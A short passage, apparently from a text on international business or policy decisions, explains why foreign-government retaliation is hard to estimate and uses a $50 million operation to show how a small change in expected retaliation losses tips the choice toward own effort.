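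Retaliation is the hardest input to estimate because it depends on a political decision that the other government may not yet have made. In the example of the $50 million operation, an average loss to retaliation of three days instead of two is enough to make own effort the better choice.
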